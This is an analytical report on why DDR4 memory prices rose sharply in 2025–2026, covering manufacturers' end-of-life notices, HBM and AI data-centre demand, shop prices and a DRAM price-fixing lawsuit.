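By January 2026, DDR4 spot prices were far above contract prices. Club386's *DDR4 RAM prices quadruple, as spot cost soars by 172%* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that found them up to 172% higher, so a buyer without a contract might pay 2.72 times as much as one with a contract. The headline is misleading because the 172% is the gap between two prices, not an increase over time. It is also unrelated to the 172% in Sims's *AI boom drives record 172% surge in DRAM prices* (2025), which is the rise in DRAM contract prices over the year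 to the third quarter of 2025.

Goldman's figure is a maximum, but the benchmark chip came close to it.

| Date | Spot price, 8Gb DDR4 | Contract price that month | Spot above contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | $5.95 | $6.30 | −6% |
| Mid-October 2025 | $7.06 | $7.00 | +1% |
| Early March 2026 | $33.02 | $13.00 | +154% |
| 28 July 2026 | $42.08 | $24 | +75% |
| 24 November 2026 | $43.32 | $28 | +55% |

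The 2025 spot prices are from TrendForce, and the March and July prices are from Mobius Materials. The last price is from GSMinfo's *Ціни на пам'ять DDR4 нарешті почали знижуватися після рекордного подорожчання* (2026), which also reports that the spot price was about $46.80 at the start of November.

The president of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, 李培瑛, blamed speculation for the gap. In 聯合新聞網's *DRAM缺貨效應持續擴大 南亞科4月營收衝上254.91億元月增逾四成*, he says traders pushed some products from a reasonable price of about $20 to $45–50, before prices fell back to $30–35 in the spring. Nanya had an interest in presenting that fall as a correction, since it was about to raise its own contract prices. Later contract prices make his account harder to accept in full. If he meant chips like the benchmark, large buyers were paying his "reasonable" $20 by May and $28 by November.

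The gap narrowed mainly because contract prices caught up. Between early March and late July, the spot price rose 27% and the contract price rose 85%. The gap helps explain why contract prices could keep rising after the spring, when the spot price of DDR4 had its first monthly fall in over a year. A manufacturer negotiating in April could point to a spot price more than double what its customer was paying, and even a noticeably lower spot price would have left room for an increase.

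### What happened to prices in shops?

One popular kit, Corsair's 32 GB Vengeance LPX DDR4-3200, cost $47.49 in May 2025 and $262.99 in January 2026, according to Club386. Its price and that of the benchmark chip both rose to 5.5 times their earlier level over those eight months, with the chip going from $2.10 to $11.50.

For later prices we have to use averages for similar kits. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* (2026) uses data from the price-comparison site PCPartPicker. It reports that the average DDR4-3200 kit of two 16 GB modules rose 168%, from $105 in August 2025 to $281 in August 2026. Burke and colleagues found a rise of 294% for 32 GB DDR4 kits over almost the same year. The two samples differ, and the starting price may explain much of the gap. Tom's Hardware's *RAM price tracking 2026* (2026) reports that such kits commonly sold for $60–90 in October 2025.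 A rise from $71 to $281 would be about 294%.

All these sources show that DDR4 kits became much more expensive, but shop prices have risen less than the benchmark since January. In the tracker, 32 GB kits were $150–180 that month, well below the price of the Corsair kit. The August average of $281 is 7% to 87% higher, depending on which January price we start from. The benchmark rose 117% over the same period.

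A 32 GB kit holds as much memory as 32 benchmark chips. At contract prices, those chips would have cost $67.20 in May 2025 and $368 in January 2026, and the Corsair kit sold for about 71% of that both times. In August 2026 the chips would have cost $800, and the average kit sold for only 35% of that.

Cheaper grades of chip could explain much of this, as they could for the DDR5 kits. GSMinfo reports that DDR4 chips sold after only basic testing cost $12.48 on the spot market in late November, less than a third of the price of a standard 8Gb chip.

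DDR4 has not become more expensive than DDR5 in shops either. In August 2026, the average 32 GB DDR4-3200 kit cost $281 and an equivalent DDR5-5600 kit cost $528. DDR4 was therefore still cheaper for someone upgrading an old PC, even though PC makers were paying more per gigabit for it than for DDR5.

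## Why did the largest manufacturers stop making DDR4?

DDR4 was cheap when Samsung, SK hynix and Micron planned to stop making it. DDR5 was replacing it, Chinese competitors were selling it at about half price, and the same factories could earn more by making newer kinds of memory. In the first half of 2025 the three companies told many of their customers when supply would end, and those customers rushed to stock up. Samsung and SK hynix later kept some production going for longer, mainly for servers. In late 2026 the large manufacturers were still making some DDR4 but continuing to cut back.

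### The market before 2025

DRAM manufacturers' combined revenue grew 13.6% to $26.02 billion in the third quarter of 2024. TrendForce, in a release that appears in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Micron*, attributed the growth to demand for DDR5 and HBM in data centres. But shipments of DDR4 and of LPDDR4, its low-power version for phones, fell because Chinese phone brands were using up old stock and Chinese DRAM makers were adding capacity.

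The most important of those makers was CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest DRAM company. TechPowerUp reports that CXMT and a smaller rival, Fujian Jinhua, increased DDR4 production and priced it aggressively, and that in late 2024 Chinese DRAM was offered at half the price of its South Korean equivalent. In *CXMT to scrap DDR4 in policy-fueled pivot*, published in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Han and Li write that CXMT used Taiwanese distributors to reach markets such as India, and that it began mass-producing DDR4 only in late 2024. That date is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's account, in which Chinese expansion was already hurting DDR4 shipments in the third quarter.

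The benchmark chip's price fell by a fifth in November 2024. Contract prices for conventional DRAM were still falling in the first quarter of 2025, when industry revenue dropped 5.5%, according to TrendForce data in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DDR4*. Manufacturers deciding what to do with their DDR4 lines that winter had no reason to expect a shortage.

DDR4 was also due for replacement. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 production expected to continue until 2026* explains that an old memory standard usually starts to decline two to three years after its successor is released. JEDEC published DDR5 in July 2020, so by that rule DDR4's decline should have begun in 2022 or 2023, and the 2025 withdrawal was, if anything, late.

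The processes used to make DDR4 were ageing too. Manufacturers call successive generations of process 1z, 1α (or 1a), 1β and 1γ, and each fits more memory than the last onto a wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. Samsung and SK hynix were making DDR4 on 1z, which Han and Li note does not need the extreme-ultraviolet machines that newer processes use. Micron made most of its DDR4 on 1α. None of the three was designing DDR4 for the newest processes, so each time a factory upgraded a line, it had less room for DDR4. The old lines were cheap to run, since Samsung had already written off the cost of its 1z equipment, but they took up space that could have produced newer memory.

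Micron, at least, was giving up very little revenue. In Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra put DDR4 at a low single-digit percentage of revenue in the second half of the fiscal year. Micron's revenue was $9.3 billion in the third quarter, and it expected $10.7 billion in the fourth. If "low single-digit" means 1–3%, DDR4 accounted for $200–600 million of the $20 billion total for those two quarters.

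### The end-of-life notices

All three companies had told customers in early 2024 that they would wind down DDR4, according to a report in Maeil Business Newspaper that TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Delay Phase-out to 2026* (2025) relays. (TrendForce News is a news desk separate from the firm's researchers.) The dates came a year later. These were the original plans:

| Company | Notice | Last orders | Last shipments | Customers it would still supply |
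|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | April 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | long-term automotive, industrial and telecoms customers |
| SK hynix | around May 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | customers with long-term contracts or niche uses |
| Micron | early 2025 | no date reported | late 2025 to early 2026 | automotive, industrial, defence and networking customers |
| CXMT | expected in the third quarter of 2025 | no date reported | production to end by mid-2026 | GigaDevice, a Chinese chip designer |

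Micron's plan is the best documented, because Mehrotra described it on the earnings call of 25 June 2025. Micron had sent notices "several months ago" to data-centre customers and makers of phones, PCs and consumer products, and would make its final shipments in two to three quarters. It promised the exempt customers several more years of supply. Some press reports, including TrendForce News' *Micron Confirms DDR4 Phase-Out with EOL Notices* (2025), repeated a claim that shipments would end in two to three months, which looks like a confusion of months with quarters.

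We have to rely on the trade press for the Korean companies. Han and Chen's *SK Hynix to end DDR4 production by 2Q26, sparks supply crunch* reports that SK hynix sent its notice soon after Samsung's announcement in early April. The order and shipment dates are from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, as summarised in TrendForce News' *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung discontinuing DDR4 production in late 2025* gives the same dates for Samsung's laptop and desktop modules. It reports that Samsung wanted to free capacity for more profitable memory, and suggests cheap Chinese chips as a further reason.

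Press reports are also the source for CXMT's plan, which was to stop making DDR4 for PCs and servers but keep a few lines making consumer-grade chips for GigaDevice, which has no factories of its own. By September 2025 Maeil was reporting an earlier end, within that year. Han and Li's industry sources said the decision followed government policy, because Beijing wanted its main chipmakers to concentrate on AI and cloud infrastructure. CXMT aimed to have DDR5 make up more than 60% of its output by the end of 2025. The company whose prices had made DDR4 unattractive to the other manufacturers was therefore leaving much of the market at almost the same time as they were, so they could not count on it to supply the customers they were dropping.

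TrendForce found that the early notices mostly concerned servers and PCs, and that consumer DRAM, which is mainly DDR4, was staying in production. But the exemptions were of limited value to makers of consumer devices, who place small orders and are supplied after server and PC makers when manufacturers ration memory. TrendForce's *DDR4, LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) reports that the contract price of consumer DDR4 rose 60–85% in July 2025.

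### How a notice raises demand

An end-of-life notice sets a last date for orders and a later one for deliveries. Micron's *End of Life for V00H DDR3 2GB and 4GB SODIMM* (2025), issued on 11 July 2025 for some older laptop modules, gives customers until 30 January 2026 to order and sets 30 January 2027 as the last shipping date. Customers cannot cancel, reschedule or return these orders.

A company that uses 100,000 chips a quarter and plans to make its product for three more years would normally order 100,000 at a time. Once the supplier sets a last-order date, the company has to order 1.2 million, redesign the product, or hope to find another supplier. Its orders are many times larger for a few months, even though it still uses chips at the same rate. Other buyers do the same at the same time, and some order extra because they don't trust the supplier to deliver in full.

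Equipment makers then pass the deadline on to their customers. Cisco (2025) announced on 30 June 2025 that it would stop selling certain DDR4 memory for its M6 servers, with last orders on 30 December and last shipments on 30 March 2026. Another version of the announcement (Cisco, 2025) gives both dates as about three months earlier. Either way, owners of those servers had a reason to buy spare memory in the second half of 2025, when DDR4 was already scarce.

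TrendForce's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) attributes "aggressive restocking" of older memory to the notices, and reports that server customers had begun buying early in the second quarter. SK hynix took a similar view on its July earnings call, describing the surge as short-term and "driven by supply concerns".

Rumours about CXMT added to the rush. Han and Li report that Nanya's 8Gb DDR4 chips rose from just over $1 to $2.50 in China, partly because traders expected CXMT to leave the DDR4 market. In mid-June, Nanya reportedly stopped quoting prices. *DDR4 Spot Prices Reportedly Double* (TrendForce News, 2025) reports that the spot price of the mainstream 8Gb chip then rose 12.7% in a week to $5.155, almost twice that month's contract price of $2.60. Contract prices did not close that gap until September.

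The timing is good evidence that expectations helped raise prices. Samsung's last shipments were not due until December 2025, but by November the benchmark chip already cost at least $7.70, 5.7 times its price in March. The vaguer warnings of early 2024 had not kept DDR4 from getting cheaper late that year. Fixed dates and the prospect of losing the cheap Chinese alternative seem to have made the difference.

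Stockpiling was only one cause of the rise. Manufacturers were already moving production to DDR5 and server memory, and by June 2025 Micron was rationing DDR4 among its customers. PC brands were also building up stocks in case the United States raised import tariffs. Because all of this happened within a few months, it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the notices.

### Why the postponements did not restore supply

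By July 2025, some suppliers had postponed ending server DDR4 production because second-quarter demand was so strong. In August, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Samsung would keep its 1z lines running until the end of the year. A month later, Maeil reported that Samsung would continue through 2026 and that SK hynix had told customers it would too. SK hynix was also raising DDR4 output at its older factories in Wuxi, China. Micron appeared to be keeping to its plan.

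TrendForce News' *DDR4, DDR5 October Prices to See Double-Digit Gains* (2025) relays a Commercial Times estimate that, even with Samsung and SK hynix delaying their exit from DDR4, supply would fall 10–15% short of demand from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The gap in September 2025 was 2%. The estimate comes from unnamed industry sources, and it is not clear whether they counted stockpiling as demand. If they did, the shortfall in chips that customers actually needed was smaller.

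A gap of that size was enough to raise the benchmark price from $6.30 in September 2025 to $21 the next June because a device built for DDR4 cannot use any other type of memory. The price had to rise until some customers stopped buying.

Much of the extra output was never available to most buyers. Han and Chen report in *Samsung slows DDR4 phase-out, reportedly requires NCNR contracts for server customers* that in the last quarter of 2025 Samsung planned to sign long-term contracts that barred customers from cancelling orders or returning goods. SemiMedia found that interest came mainly from server and industrial customers, with little from consumer companies. Such contracts would protect Samsung if DDR4 prices collapsed, but few makers of cheap consumer devices could commit to them.

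Tom's Hardware and SemiMedia both report the price of these contracts as more than $20 for a 16 GB module, but at December's contract prices the chips in such a module were worth at least $135. The figure probably refers to a 16-gigabit (16Gb) chip instead. At $20, that would be $10 per 8Gb, which is within the range of $8.47 to $10.45 for the benchmark chip that month. If so, Samsung was asking for roughly the going contract rate, and its customers were getting a secure supply but not a discount.

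The increase at Wuxi was short-lived. By January 2026, SK hynix had finished upgrading the site from 1z to 1a, and about 90% of its capacity of 180,000–190,000 wafers a month was running on the newer process, according to TrendForce News' *Out with the Old* (2026). That left about 18,000–19,000 wafers a month on older processes. TrendForce News treats the upgrade as part of SK hynix's move away from DDR4, but it does not prove that Wuxi stopped making DDR4, because Micron makes DDR4 on 1α, a process of the same generation.

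The same article reports TrendForce's view that Samsung was "sticking firmly" to its end-of-life plan and that DDR4 supply would drop sharply in 2026. This seems to contradict the DIGITIMES report from a month earlier. Both could be right if Samsung kept making a smaller amount of DDR4 for customers with binding contracts and continued phasing out sales to everyone else.

Manufacturers did not go back to DDR4, even though it now cost more per gigabit than DDR5, partly because a DDR4 wafer yields less memory. Micron reported that its 1γ process fits 30% more bits into the same area than 1β. If a DDR5 line has an advantage of that size over a DDR4 line, DDR4 has to sell for 30% more per gigabit to earn the same revenue per wafer. Its premium was 61% in October 2025, enough to justify keeping an old line running, but only about 8% by September 2026. This comparison is rough, but more than one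 generation separates the 1z process used for DDR4 from the newest processes, so the true threshold is probably higher and the case for DDR4 weaker.

Manufacturers also had reason to doubt that the premium would last. Analysts told Maeil that DDR2 cost more than DDR3 for about four months during an earlier changeover. That precedent was a reasonable guide in 2025, when the companies were deciding which lines to convert, but this time the premium has lasted more than a year.

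### Where production stands in late 2026

Micron is the clearest example of a company that has narrowed its DDR4 business without closing it. In May 2026 it began making DDR4 and LPDDR4 on its 1α process in Manassas, Virginia, for customers such as carmakers and makers of industrial, medical, networking and defence equipment. SemiMedia's *Micron starts U.S. production of 1α DRAM to expand DDR4 supply* (2026) reports that Micron is investing more than $2 billion, including $275 million from the US government, and plans to quadruple the site's DDR4 wafer output by the end of the year.

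Micron is mostly relocating its DDR4 production rather than expanding it. TrendForce's *Micron's Fab 6 Starts LPDDR4 and DDR4 Production* (2026) reports that much of the equipment is coming from Micron's factories in Taiwan, which will cut 1α production and concentrate on DDR5 and HBM. TrendForce expected mass production in Virginia only near the end of 2026, and found no plan to raise Micron's total capacity for LPDDR4 or DDR4. It estimated that DDR4 would make up about 7% of Micron's DRAM output in 2026, and that this share was falling. TrendForce's *Micron Legacy DRAM in US* (2026) predicted that the move would reduce the world's output of legacy memory.

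Samsung's position is less certain. In April 2026, 聯合新聞網's *三星LPDDR4停產…報價持續上衝 台廠迎轉單* reported that Samsung had stopped accepting orders for LPDDR4 and the related LPDDR4X and would only deliver existing orders. *Samsung to shutter LPDDR4 memory production by the end of 2026* (Ganti, 2026) reports that production itself will stop by the end of the year. The Taiwanese report also implies that Samsung had ended production of its 1z DDR4 after postponing the end date, but it may mean only that Samsung had stopped taking new orders. According to TechRadar's *Samsung could follow Micron by outsourcing DDR5 and SSD production* (2026), Samsung is building a $1.5 billion plant in Vietnam that will test DDR4, LPDDR4 and other older products, so it probably expects to still have DDR4 to test.

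SK hynix's remaining output is the hardest to estimate. The company had planned to ship its last ordinary DDR4 in April 2026, then extended production later into the year, but by January it had converted most of the factory where it made the extra chips. The rest presumably goes to customers with long-term contracts. CXMT was still supplying some DDR4 through GigaDevice in the spring.

TrendForce found in October that, despite record prices, the large manufacturers were still cutting consumer DRAM at the same pace as before, and that buyers depended heavily on Taiwanese suppliers (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

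The withdrawal has spread beyond DDR4. Korean and American suppliers announced cuts to LPDDR4X from April 2025, before many phone processors could use its successor, and phone makers bought in a panic. TrendForce raised its forecast for that summer's contract price increase from 23–28% to 38–43%, the largest quarterly rise in nearly a decade. Micron's *End of Life for LPDDR4 Z41M 8Gb SDP 200b x32 Non-Automotive Packages* (2025) then discontinued one 8Gb LPDDR4 chip for everyone except carmakers. The large suppliers are also phasing out DDR3 and GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory.

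## How much of the rise is due to AI?

AI is probably the main reason DDR4 became as expensive as it did, but it did not start the rise. The benchmark chip's price roughly quintupled between March and October 2025, mostly because manufacturers were withdrawing DDR4 and customers were stocking up. DDR5 then rose even faster than DDR4, as companies building AI data centres ordered far more memory than factories could make. In the quarter when DDR4 rose 24%, DDR5 rose 20%, so most of that increase was common to both types.

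### How HBM reduces the supply of other memory

A DRAM factory's output depends on how many wafers it can process and how many bits it gets from each. Wafers have to be processed in a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the chips, and cleanrooms take years to build. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027 and the first supply from a New York factory in 2030. On its June 2026 call, Micron blamed the slow pace partly on permits, energy supply and a shortage of skilled construction workers.

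Until new cleanrooms open, a manufacturer produces more bits of memory mainly by converting its lines to newer processes, as SK hynix did at Wuxi. This raises total output but often ends production of the DDR4 made on the old process.

According to Micron, a wafer of HBM yields only a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, a "trade ratio" of 3 to 1. HBM chips are larger for the same capacity because they need room for thousands of vertical connections through the silicon, and one faulty chip can spoil a whole stack. The ratio increases with each generation of HBM. S&P Global (2026), summarising a Micron executive's remarks in June, put it at more than 3 to 1.

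Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a month, all of them DDR5, and each yields one unit of memory. It then moves 12 wafers to HBM:

- DDR5 output falls from 100 units to 88
- HBM output is 12 ÷ 3 = 4 units
- total output falls from 100 units to 92

Buyers of ordinary memory now have 12% less to buy. To make 100 units of DDR5 again, the factory would have to fit almost 14% more memory onto each of the other 88 wafers (100 ÷ 88 = 1.136). If the next generation of HBM needed four wafers per unit, the same 4 units would take 16 wafers and DDR5 output would drop to 84.

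The 12 wafers are only an illustration. The industry's total output did not fall, and in December 2025 Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025. HBM slowed the growth in supply of other memory while demand for that memory was growing faster.

AI affects DDR4 indirectly. Manufacturers make HBM on recent processes, so it takes wafers from DDR5 first. To restore DDR5 output, a manufacturer may then convert an older line from DDR4 to DDR5, which reduces the supply of DDR4.

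### Why AI services also need ordinary memory

AI data centres use large amounts of conventional DRAM as well as HBM. AI models run mostly on GPUs, specialised processors with HBM beside them, but the GPUs work alongside general-purpose processors (CPUs), which use conventional memory. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) explains that AI companies' needs broadened as they went from training models to running them for users. Cloud companies started ordering more general-purpose servers in addition to AI servers, along with standard server memory modules (RDIMMs) of many capacities.

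AI agents further increase the need for CPUs. An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching files and running code, and much of that work runs on CPUs. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a move from roughly one CPU for every four GPUs towards one for every GPU. Counterpoint put the ratio at one CPU for every two GPUs by the third quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026).

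A data centre with 1,000 GPUs would therefore have 500 CPUs instead of 250, and would need twice as much conventional memory even if the amount per CPU stayed the same. Newer CPUs often have more. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, for example, each CPU socket has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

In the quarter of the 24% rise, conventional DRAM contract prices rose mainly because North American cloud companies ordered extra RDIMMs after concluding their multi-year agreements, according to TrendForce figures published by udn. New servers mostly use DDR5, so few of these orders were for DDR4. But the orders took up factory capacity, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026) reports that suppliers put server customers ahead of PC and phone makers.

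No one has published a split of server orders between AI and other work. A cloud company can use the same server for an AI agent one day and a payroll system the next, and some new servers only replace old ones. Counting all server demand as AI demand would overstate AI's part in the shortage, though the analysts who track this demand agree that AI is the reason it grew so quickly.

### Which memory earns the most?

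In mid-2025, manufacturers had a reason to prefer HBM. TrendForce estimated that HBM3e sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5. A wafer of HBM3e held a third as many bits, so it brought in at least a third more revenue (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33), although stacking the chips added to the cost.

By autumn 2026 the order had reversed. The table compares what a manufacturer could earn from the same wafer by making different kinds of memory. The last column is the wafer's revenue divided by the number of gigabits of DDR5 it could have held.

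| Memory | Price per gigabit | Bits per wafer (DDR5 = 1) | Revenue per gigabit of DDR5 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | $3.00 | 1 | $3.00 |
| DDR4 | $3.25 | about 0.77 | about $2.50 |
| HBM4 | about $4.00 | about 0.33 | about $1.33 |

The DDR4 and DDR5 prices are September's benchmark contract prices. The HBM4 price is the level a Counterpoint analyst expected it to approach, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The DDR4 row assumes that a DDR5 wafer holds 30% more bits, which probably overstates what a DDR4 wafer brings in. Large cloud companies pay less than the benchmark for DDR5, but even at $1.90 per gigabit, Counterpoint's average for all DRAM, a DDR5 wafer would bring in about 43% more than an HBM4 wafer.

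Manufacturers continued to make HBM partly because they had already sold it. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Even so, TrendForce had predicted in October 2025 that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e in the first quarter of 2026, and that suppliers might then give it more capacity. PC Gamer's *There is no scenario where memory prices correct in the second half* reports that Counterpoint saw manufacturers starting to favour ordinary memory by March. According to Counterpoint data in GamesBeat (2026), HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, while conventional DRAM prices surged.

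In 2026, server DDR5 probably put more pressure on DDR4 than HBM did. In Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, HBM revenue almost doubled, but its share of the DRAM market fell because DDR revenue grew 500% in a year.

Micron's accounts show the same reversal. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* gives the operating margin, the share of revenue left after all operating costs, for each of Micron's business units.

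| Micron business unit | Fiscal 4th quarter 2025 | Fiscal 4th quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile and client (phones and PCs) | 29% | 88% |
| Core data centre | 25% | 85% |
| Automotive and embedded | 20% | 79% |
| Cloud memory | 48% | 76% |

Micron's cloud unit, which sells its HBM, went from having the highest margin to having the lowest. Micron doesn't publish a margin for DDR4, but its automotive and embedded unit serves many of the customers Micron still makes DDR4 for.

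Micron's phone and PC unit had the highest margin, yet it was the only unit to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. A company seeking only that quarter's profit would have shipped more to that unit's customers. Micron may have had to meet commitments to data-centre customers, or phone and PC makers may have refused to buy more at those prices. The margins also include NAND flash storage, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

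### Did AI cause the DDR4 rise?

Prices rose for every major kind of DRAM even though phone and PC makers, some of its largest customers, were buying less. TechRadar reported that phone and PC shipments were down about 20% by the third quarter of 2026. Expensive memory caused part of that fall, so it is not independent evidence of AI's role. But demand from phones and PCs clearly wasn't raising prices, and data centres were the only other market large enough to do so.

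Little of the boom in DRAM revenue came from selling more chips. Counterpoint's figures put third-quarter revenue at 4.69 times its level a year earlier. Shipments grew by only about 4%, but that was growth since the previous quarter, according to IT之家, so we cannot divide one figure by the other. If shipments grew by about 20% over the full year, in line with Micron's forecast for 2026, the average price of DRAM rose to about 3.9 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.20). The benchmark DDR4 chip's quarterly average price rose to 4.7 times its earlier level, from about $5.30 to $25. DDR4's multiple was therefore only about a fifth higher than that of DRAM in general.

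Prices in the record first quarter of 2026 also suggest a cause that affected all memory. Consumer DRAM, much of it DDR4 and older, rose 75–80%, while conventional DRAM as a whole rose 93–98%, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq. If the withdrawal of old products had been the main cause that quarter, old memory should have risen the most. Counterpoint did find a larger increase for an 8 GB DDR4 laptop module (180%) than for a 64 GB DDR5 server module (150%). But the benchmark chip rose at most 62%, so Counterpoint must have been measuring different deals.

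Timing is the main reason to doubt that AI was the sole cause. TrendForce's forecasts show roughly when the surge in data-centre orders reached contract prices. It first forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 29 October it raised this to 18–23% because of orders from cloud companies. Four weeks later, according to Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), it expected DRAM prices including HBM to rise 45–55%. In December, Micron said that AI data-centre plans had sharply raised its customers' forecasts "over the last few months".

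By October 2025, the price of the benchmark DDR4 chip had been rising for six months and was 5.2 times its March level. DDR5 prices rose much more slowly. If DDR4 was 4% more expensive per gigabit than DDR5 in July, as The Asia Business Daily reported, a 16Gb DDR5 chip cost about $7.50 that month. It cost $8.70 in October, 16% more, while the price of DDR4 rose 79% over the same period. Shop prices also rose for DDR4 some months before they did for DDR5. A general shortage caused by AI would not have affected the older memory so much earlier.

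HBM's use of wafers wasn't enough to make DDR4 scarce either. Manufacturers were already expanding HBM production in 2024, and DDR4 got cheaper that year. AI may have influenced the decision to stop making DDR4, since HBM and server DDR5 were more profitable to make. But DDR4 was due for replacement anyway, and cheap Chinese chips had made it unattractive to manufacturers.

DDR3 and DDR2 prices are a useful test of AI's direct effect because new AI servers don't use either type. Those prices rose 20–40% in March 2026, when the DDR4 benchmark did not move. According to TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq, Taiwanese manufacturers had switched capacity to DDR4 to serve customers the large manufacturers had dropped, and had little left when demand for the older types grew. This supports the phase-out as the immediate cause. Direct demand from AI data centres cannot explain the rise in DDR2 prices,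 but AI could still be an indirect cause to the extent that it hastened the phase-out.

### Tariffs, withheld stock and a market of three suppliers

Some PC brands bought memory early in 2025 because they feared US import tariffs. That would have raised prices at first, but a company that buys ahead needs less later, so the effect should have faded or reversed within a few quarters. Tariffs give companies a reason to stock up on DDR5 as well as DDR4, so they don't easily explain why DDR4 prices rose several times faster in mid-2025. Early buying probably made the first months of the rise steeper and had little effect on prices in 2026.

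Another explanation is that manufacturers kept memory off the market to raise its price. There is some evidence that they restricted sales in late 2026. *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026) reported that manufacturers were tightening supply as they signed more long-term agreements. Six weeks later, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) quoted industry sources who expected the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters.

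A 30–50% fall in total output is unlikely, because TrendForce expected manufacturers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter of 2026 as they added capacity and moved to newer processes. The figure more likely describes a fall in the supply left for module makers and other customers without long-term agreements. If so, manufacturers were moving memory from these customers to those with agreements. That would raise prices for customers without agreements, including many DDR4 buyers, even if nobody was stockpiling chips.

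Manufacturers also had little stock to hold back when the general surge began. TrendForce described their inventories as depleted in November 2025. Nanya's president blamed traders for the very high spot prices of early 2026, but traders' hoarding affects contract prices only indirectly, through the prices manufacturers can ask for in the next round of talks.

The small number of suppliers probably made the rise larger. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earned 91.5% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Each company knows that a large increase in its own output would lower the price of everything it sells, so it may expand cautiously even without an agreement with its rivals. But the same three companies dominated the market in 2024, when DDR4 fell to $1.35. Concentration can explain why supply responded slowly to high prices, but not why prices began to rise in April 2025.

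### Did the manufacturers agree to restrict supply?

On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses filed a proposed class action, *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics*, in a federal court in California. They allege that the three largest DRAM manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have conspired since October 2022 to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026) quotes the complaint, which accuses the companies of having "simultaneously cut production" and of coordinating both a shift to HBM and an exit from DDR3 and DDR4. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to end the alleged restrictions.

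The companies deny that they coordinated. In September they asked the court to dismiss the case as a "repackaged version" of an earlier one (Varona, 2026, *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*). They also argue that each company was acting in its own interest and that all three behaved alike because they faced the same market pressures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*.

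The industry's history partly supports each side. Samsung and the predecessor of SK hynix pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices between 1998 and 2002. They were fined $300 million and $185 million respectively, while Micron escaped a penalty by cooperating, TrendForce reports. But a later suit over production cuts from 2016 onwards failed. In 2022 an appeals court found that "lawful, unchoreographed free-market behavior" was the more likely explanation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, Micron, SK Hynix Dodge DRAM Price Fixing Lawsuit* (2022).

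US law allows competitors to make the same decisions independently, so plaintiffs without direct proof of an agreement have to point to "plus factors", such as steps a company would be unlikely to take unless it knew its rivals would do the same. When the plaintiffs filed the new suit, James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, thought the shift to HBM might decide the case, because they were relying on it as evidence of an agreement.

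On 14 November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. The companies had compared themselves to competitors who watch each other like hawks, and Wise replied that the allegations were "more akin to hawks flying in formation", according to *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The ruling means only that an agreement is plausible if the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The companies must answer the complaint by 7 December, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

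The most detailed account of her reasoning is in Freedom Bunker's *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), which reposts an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge and is not a strong source. By that account, HBM mattered less than James expected. The judge accepted that the shift to HBM proved nothing by itself, since HBM was more profitable, and she set aside the claims about DDR3 because Micron had continued to make it. She gave more weight to four other allegations:

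- none of the companies added much capacity for conventional DRAM, despite very high prices
- all three signed long-term contracts for HBM, while Samsung and SK hynix reportedly refused them to large buyers of conventional DRAM
- all three announced the end of mainstream DDR4 in the same quarter of 2025
- from January 2026, all three asked customers nearly identical questions before selling to them

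Several facts weaken the DDR4 allegation. All three manufacturers had warned customers in early 2024, and Micron sent its notices months before it discussed them in June 2025. CXMT, which is not a defendant, was also planning to leave much of the DDR4 market. Prices were so low that each company had its own reason to stop making DDR4.

The lack of new capacity also has an innocent explanation. To open a factory in time to relieve the 2026 shortage, a manufacturer would have had to commit to it by about 2024, when DDR4 was getting cheaper. Micron later raised its investment budget for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion and brought forward its Idaho factory, although it intended most of the extra money for HBM and its newest process. The near-identical questions to customers are harder to explain by market pressure alone, but they appeared long after DDR4 prices began to rise, so they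 can't have started the rise.

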